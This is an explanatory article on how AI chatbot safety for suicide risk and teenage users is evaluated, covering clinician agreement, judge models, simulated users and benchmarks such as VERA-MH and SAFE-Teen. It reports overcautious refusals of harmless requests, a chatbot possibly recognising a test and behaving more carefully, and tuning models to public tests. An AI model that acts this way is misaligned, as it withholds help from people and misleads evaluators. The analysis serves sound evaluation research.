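For half of its flags to be right, the detector would have to avoid flagging about 99.86 percent of the users who show no signs. Flagging single messages is harder still. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain such signs, and at that rate the same detector would be right about once in 22 flags.

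Human reviewers can correct false flags, but checking every flag would take a very large staff. On a service with 800 million weekly users, this detector would flag about 9 million people a week. If each case took five minutes to review, the company would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers.

False alarms also inflate the statistics. A company that counted this detector's flags would conclude that 1.14 percent of its users were planning suicide, more than seven times the true figure. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

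Comparing two versions of a chatbot in live use is difficult because few users are at risk. Suppose a developer gives each version to 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,500 are at risk, and the old version responds badly to 2 percent of those at risk, or 30 people. If the new version were 50 percent worse, it would respond badly to about 45, a difference near the limit of what chance could produce. With 100,000 people per version, the developer would be comparing three bad cases with four or five. Developers therefore rely heavily on testing with difficult conversations they have selected or invented.

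### Clinicians who disagree about a good reply

Someone then has to decide which replies are good. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time. Some of that agreement is chance, since two raters who each approved 70 percent of replies at random would agree 58 percent of the time. Researchers therefore often use a scale on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In this example, agreeing 74 percent of the time would score only about 0.38.

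OpenAI's automated tests gave the October model more than 90 percent, but they measured compliance with the company's own guide, and clinicians might judge far fewer than nine in ten of its replies to be good. Suppose a clinician disagreed with the guide as often as with a colleague, about 26 percent of the time. If the guide approved 91 of 100 replies, the clinician would approve about 70. Even if the guide approved all 100, the clinician would approve only 74. These numbers are only a rough illustration, because real disagreements probably cluster in borderline cases.

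Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found that experts' disagreements about chatbot replies were not random, which makes averaging more opinions less useful. Three psychiatrists used the same scoring guide to rate 360 replies on eight qualities. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually want as a minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about ADHD. Some consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

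Interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists had different ideas of good care. One put immediate safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave more weight to culture. If one rates a reply 1 because it delays the hotline number and another rates it 5 because it keeps a frightened person talking, the average of 3 represents neither view. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is, but their disagreement shows that training a model on average ratings may hide a choice between different ideas of good care.

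Clinicians agree more when the questions they are asked are narrower. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial in which clinicians gave inconsistent safety ratings before they had structured training. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians used a 30-item form to judge 90 simulated conversations, and their agreement was 0.77 after allowing for chance. Even with the form, they disagreed about a quarter of the time, most often between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

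How often clinicians agree also depends on what they are asked to judge. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), pairs of clinicians assessed chatbot conversations involving suicide. They gave the same answer 98.8 percent of the time on the clinical judgement the chatbot had shown, but only 65.7 percent of the time on how severe the person's suicide risk was. A company has to judge the severity of that risk whenever it decides whether to alert a parent.

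### How simulated users and judge models work

Bentley and colleagues were checking VERA-MH, an open test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. In the test, one model plays the user talking to the chatbot, and another grades the conversation. The current version has 100 invented users, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk and 10 at no risk (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026, *VERA-MH*). Each user has an age, a history and recent troubles, and tends either to disclose distress openly or only to hint at it.

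The first simulated users wrote polished paragraphs, thanked the chatbot profusely and sometimes described their state of mind between asterisks. The developers then told the model playing these users to match each person's style and to leave when the conversation stopped being useful. Many simulated users now leave the conversation in apparent frustration.

The judge model then answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, starting with those about the most serious failures. The questions cover whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the person to human care, was supportive and respected the limits of an AI. When the judge finds a failure in one of these areas, it records how serious the failure was and moves on to the next area. A developer can therefore see which question the chatbot failed.

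Bentley and colleagues found that the judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority verdict was 0.81, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another. This is good evidence that the judge applies the form as clinicians do, but it doesn't show that the judge is better than a clinician. If each clinician independently gave the right verdict 85 percent of the time, any two would agree about 75 percent of the time. A fourth clinician would match the majority of three about 81 percent of the time, because the majority is wrong less often than a single clinician. Most of the researchers and all of the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test.

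The models used as judges caught 77 to 85 percent of the ratings that clinicians had marked as potentially very harmful. Such errors matter more as chatbots improve. Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 4 percent of safe ones. If a chatbot's rate of harmful replies fell from 20 percent to 2 percent, the measured rate would fall only from 19 percent to 5.5 percent, so a tenfold improvement would look less than fourfold.

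*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, April 2026) shows how a judge's errors can build up over repeated attempts. In this test, one small model, GPT-4o-mini, both played a therapy client and judged the chatbot's replies for 28 kinds of harm, such as fostering dependence or making clients doubt their own perceptions. If it found too little harm, it revised the client's approach and tried again, for up to five rounds. Against eight chatbots, it succeeded in 53 to 87 percent of cases on the first attempt and eventually in 91 to nearly 100 percent.

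Repetition alone could explain much of that rise. A chatbot that failed half of all attempts would fail at least once in five tries about 97 percent of the time, even if the revisions had no effect. False alarms build up in the same way. A judge that wrongly flagged 10 percent of harmless conversations would report harm at least once in five harmless tries about 41 percent of the time.

Lee and colleagues also counted any score of 2 or more out of 5 as a failure, although their instructions to the judge label a 2 "minimal concern". One of their examples of a 2 is a counsellor who gently asks whether colleagues really meant to exclude someone from meetings.

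*MHSafeEval* uses GPT-4o-mini to judge whether chatbot replies are harmful. Two human experts agreed with its judgements on 80 and 87 percent of a sample, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.33 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement. A second judge model, from Google, agreed with GPT-4o-mini on only 41 to 62 percent of replies. Lee and colleagues treat this pattern as evidence that GPT-4o-mini does not favour chatbots from its own maker, but the larger problem is that the two models often disagreed about whether a reply was harmful at all. *MHSafeEval* is therefore useful for finding examples of failure, but its percentages are weak evidence of how often people encounter such failures.

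### Whether simulated users behave like people

Clinicians in the VERA-MH study found the simulated users mostly realistic as people with mental health concerns, but only somewhat realistic in how they wrote. The match between design and behaviour was weakest for how openly users disclosed distress. Clinicians' ratings of this matched the developers' intention only 36.5 percent of the time, although most mismatches were by one level. This matters because a test of whether a chatbot notices hints is much easier to pass if the simulated user keeps stating the problem outright.

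Realism is also hard to check because there is little to compare the simulated messages with. Belli and colleagues point out that clinicians know how people talk in therapy, which is not how they write to a chatbot. Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients with 50 real conversations with a mental health chatbot called Amanda and found that the language overlapped substantially. But the studies those conversations came from had not let people at risk continue, so the comparison covered only simulated patients with no risk and can't show whether the suicidal ones were realistic.

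Clinicians in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) rated simulated patients above the midpoint for realism, but one compared a patient's lines to "a dramatic Disney movie", and another complained that the two models got stuck arguing over metaphors. Such quirks might let a chatbot recognise a test. If it then responded more carefully, its score would overstate how well it treats real people. A developer could check for this by comparing the chatbot's replies to real and simulated messages on the same subject.

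Direct comparisons of simulated users with real people come from tests of practical tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and rarely showed realistic frustration, which made the software look more successful than it was with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for retail tasks. Tests with simulated users overstated the software's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

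A retail task is very different from a suicidal crisis, and mental health tests often make their simulated users deliberately difficult. Simulated tests could therefore overstate a chatbot's safety if a compliant user promises to call a hotline, or understate it if the user attacks every weakness and finds failures that most people would never encounter.

### Simulated teenagers

Researchers have even less evidence when the user is a teenager. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges, with GPT-5.6 Terra playing a teenager aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote the 106 situations on which the conversations were based. When a chatbot suggested outside help, the software continued the conversation in two versions, one in which the teenager agreed and one in which the teenager refused. The two versions were identical up to that point,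 so differences between the two groups of conversations mostly reflect the teenager's response.

Chatbots given no special instructions failed to discourage emotional dependence 17.6 percentage points more often when the simulated teenager refused outside help. Testing only with a simulated teenager who always agreed to see a counsellor would have hidden much of this problem.

The researchers also tried a system prompt that gave the user's age range and rules drawn from OpenAI's principles for under-18s. With this prompt, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3 to 24.9 percent. The rate for emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 percent, though many of the improved replies only partly met the standard. The rate of failure to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 percent.

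Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion if it failed in any of about nine versions of a situation, so the 43.3 percent failure rate is not the share of conversations that went wrong. When they compared single versions in which the teenager accepted or refused help, the failure rates were 19.9 and 23.7 percent. Counting the worst version is sensible for a safety test, but it gives a much higher failure rate.

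Clinicians rated Terra's messages mostly or very realistic in all 12 of their assessments, but no teenagers checked them. The judge model also had limited testing on rating replies, the hardest part of its task. It matched the clinicians' majority in 91 percent of 612 decisions, but most of these were about whether a criterion applied. In the 58 cases where both the model and the clinicians rated the reply itself, agreement was 0.66 after correcting for chance.

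Younger children are harder to imitate. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, human raters checked 100 messages from a model playing a child aged 7 to 11 and found 70 clearly childlike, 26 slightly off and 4 not childlike at all.

*Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) argues that the prompts in many child-safety benchmarks, or standard tests, sound like adults trying to trick a chatbot. The benchmarks also tend to look for forbidden content, which can miss the real danger. In the study, 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners saw a message from a 14-year-old asking for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. A reply that lists presents contains nothing forbidden, but it ignores possible abuse. The practitioners saw only single exchanges, so they could judge the reply but not what might have happened next.

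Most of these tests also reach the model through an API, bypassing the product around it. VERA-MH excludes pop-ups and human review by design, and SAFE-Teen's prompt only approximates the hidden instructions in real teen products. The Youth AI Safety Institute uses teen accounts where it can, which avoids this problem, but its testers are adults playing teenagers, and they can't run tens of thousands of conversations.

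### Private tests and changing definitions

VERA-MH is open so that anyone can inspect and improve it, but a developer could also train a model to do well with its 100 users, or run the test several times and publish the best result. Vowels and colleagues keep their 200 test cases and scoring examples private for this reason, so outsiders have to trust that the cases are fair. An independent group that held the cases and let a few reviewers inspect them would reduce both problems. A developer that keeps its own test private can still tune its model to that test.

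Results can vary widely depending on how a test defines failure. The best systems in *K-Bench* scored above 95 out of 100 for handling risk, while the chatbots in SAFE-Teen, most of them newer, failed 14 to 62 percent of criteria without special instructions. A single overall score can also hide a weakness. In *K-Bench*, the 125 combinations of model and settings averaged 99.8 for clinical judgement but only 79.9 for exploring the risk, for example by asking about it.

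Definitions also change over time, which is one reason OpenAI's scores from different months are hard to compare. Suppose a model handles 80 percent of 100 severe conversations well. If the developer adds 100 milder ones to the test and the model handles 98 percent of those well, its score rises to 89 percent even though the model hasn't improved. Developers have good reasons to broaden their tests as they learn more, but they could also keep the old test and publish both scores.

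### When caution does harm

Many benchmarks count a refusal as safe, but one practitioner interviewed by Cha and colleagues said that a child who already feels alone, and who finally asks for support and gets none, may conclude that there is no point in asking again. Others warned that badly worded help from a chatbot can frighten children away. A teenager who sees nothing wrong with having an older partner may ignore a sexual assault hotline.

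Cautious chatbots can also refuse harmless or useful requests. *AI and Suicide Prevention* describes a 2025 study in which Gemini would not say how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, and ChatGPT would not name the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Newer models may answer both questions, but a test that penalised only dangerous answers would have scored these refusals well.

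A chatbot that refuses often is not necessarily safe either. In *MHSafeEval*, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or redirected in 86 percent of cases, but the judge still found harm in 97 percent. These figures are rough because of the judge's weaknesses, but they show why a test should score refusals separately from harm. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of 610 mental health conversations taken from a test many developers use, treats refusal as a safety measure in its own right.

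### From a good reply to a safer person

VERA-MH, *K-Bench*, *MHSafeEval* and SAFE-Teen all score replies to fictional users, so they don't measure what a real person does next. A reply can satisfy every criterion and still fail to help, because the person may close the app, already know the hotline number, or call it and hang up. A clumsy reply that a judge would mark as failing might still lead someone to reach out to a friend.

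The most direct evidence would come from a randomised trial, in which researchers assign a safeguard to some people by chance and compare their outcomes with everyone else's. For suicide, such a trial would have to be very large. *AI and Suicide Prevention* quotes Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. If 3.5 percent would die without the safeguard and it prevented a tenth of those deaths, researchers would need about 41,000 high-risk people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

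ChatGPT has enough users for a trial of whether a safeguard reduces deaths or hospital visits, but OpenAI would have to find suitable participants and learn what happened to them. Chat logs do not record most deaths or hospital visits. Linking the logs to health records would require consent, and users who agreed might differ from those who refused. It would also be hard to justify withholding a safeguard from a comparison group if the company believes it could save lives.

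Trials with teenagers are even harder. Cha and colleagues note that research with young people often requires a parent's consent, which tends to exclude those at highest risk. A teenager with an abusive parent is one example. Young people may also hide sensitive information if they are not sure it will stay confidential.

Researchers could measure outcomes that are more common than deaths, such as whether someone contacted a helpline, told a trusted adult or felt safer the next day. Such studies would need far fewer participants, though none of these outcomes is the same as preventing a death. Randomising users between two reasonable approaches would also be easier to justify than withholding help. For example, a chatbot could give some users a hotline number immediately and ask others whether they were in immediate danger before giving them the number.

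When a company cannot release a feature to every account at once, it can also test the feature by choosing at random which accounts get it first and comparing them with those still waiting. OpenAI could have done this with parental alerts and asked willing families in both groups whether a crisis had led to a conversation or to medical care. Chat logs alone could mislead, because if teenagers with alerts mentioned self-harm less often, they might be feeling better or they might have stopped confiding in ChatGPT.

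Giving outside researchers access to chats would let them answer simpler questions, though it would not solve that problem. They could apply one standard to several companies' products and measure how often safeguards fail at each point in a long conversation. *AI and Suicide Prevention* describes a March 2026 workshop, attended by staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among others, where participants broadly agreed that it was not enough for companies to grade themselves by their own standards. The participants also saw a need for a neutral organisation to hold sensitive chats and make them available to researchers.

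Such an organisation would need strict limits on who could read the chats, especially those of minors. Removing names might not be enough, since a teenager's account of a family crisis can identify the family. If teenagers learned that strangers might study what they wrote, some would stop writing about the problems researchers were trying to understand.
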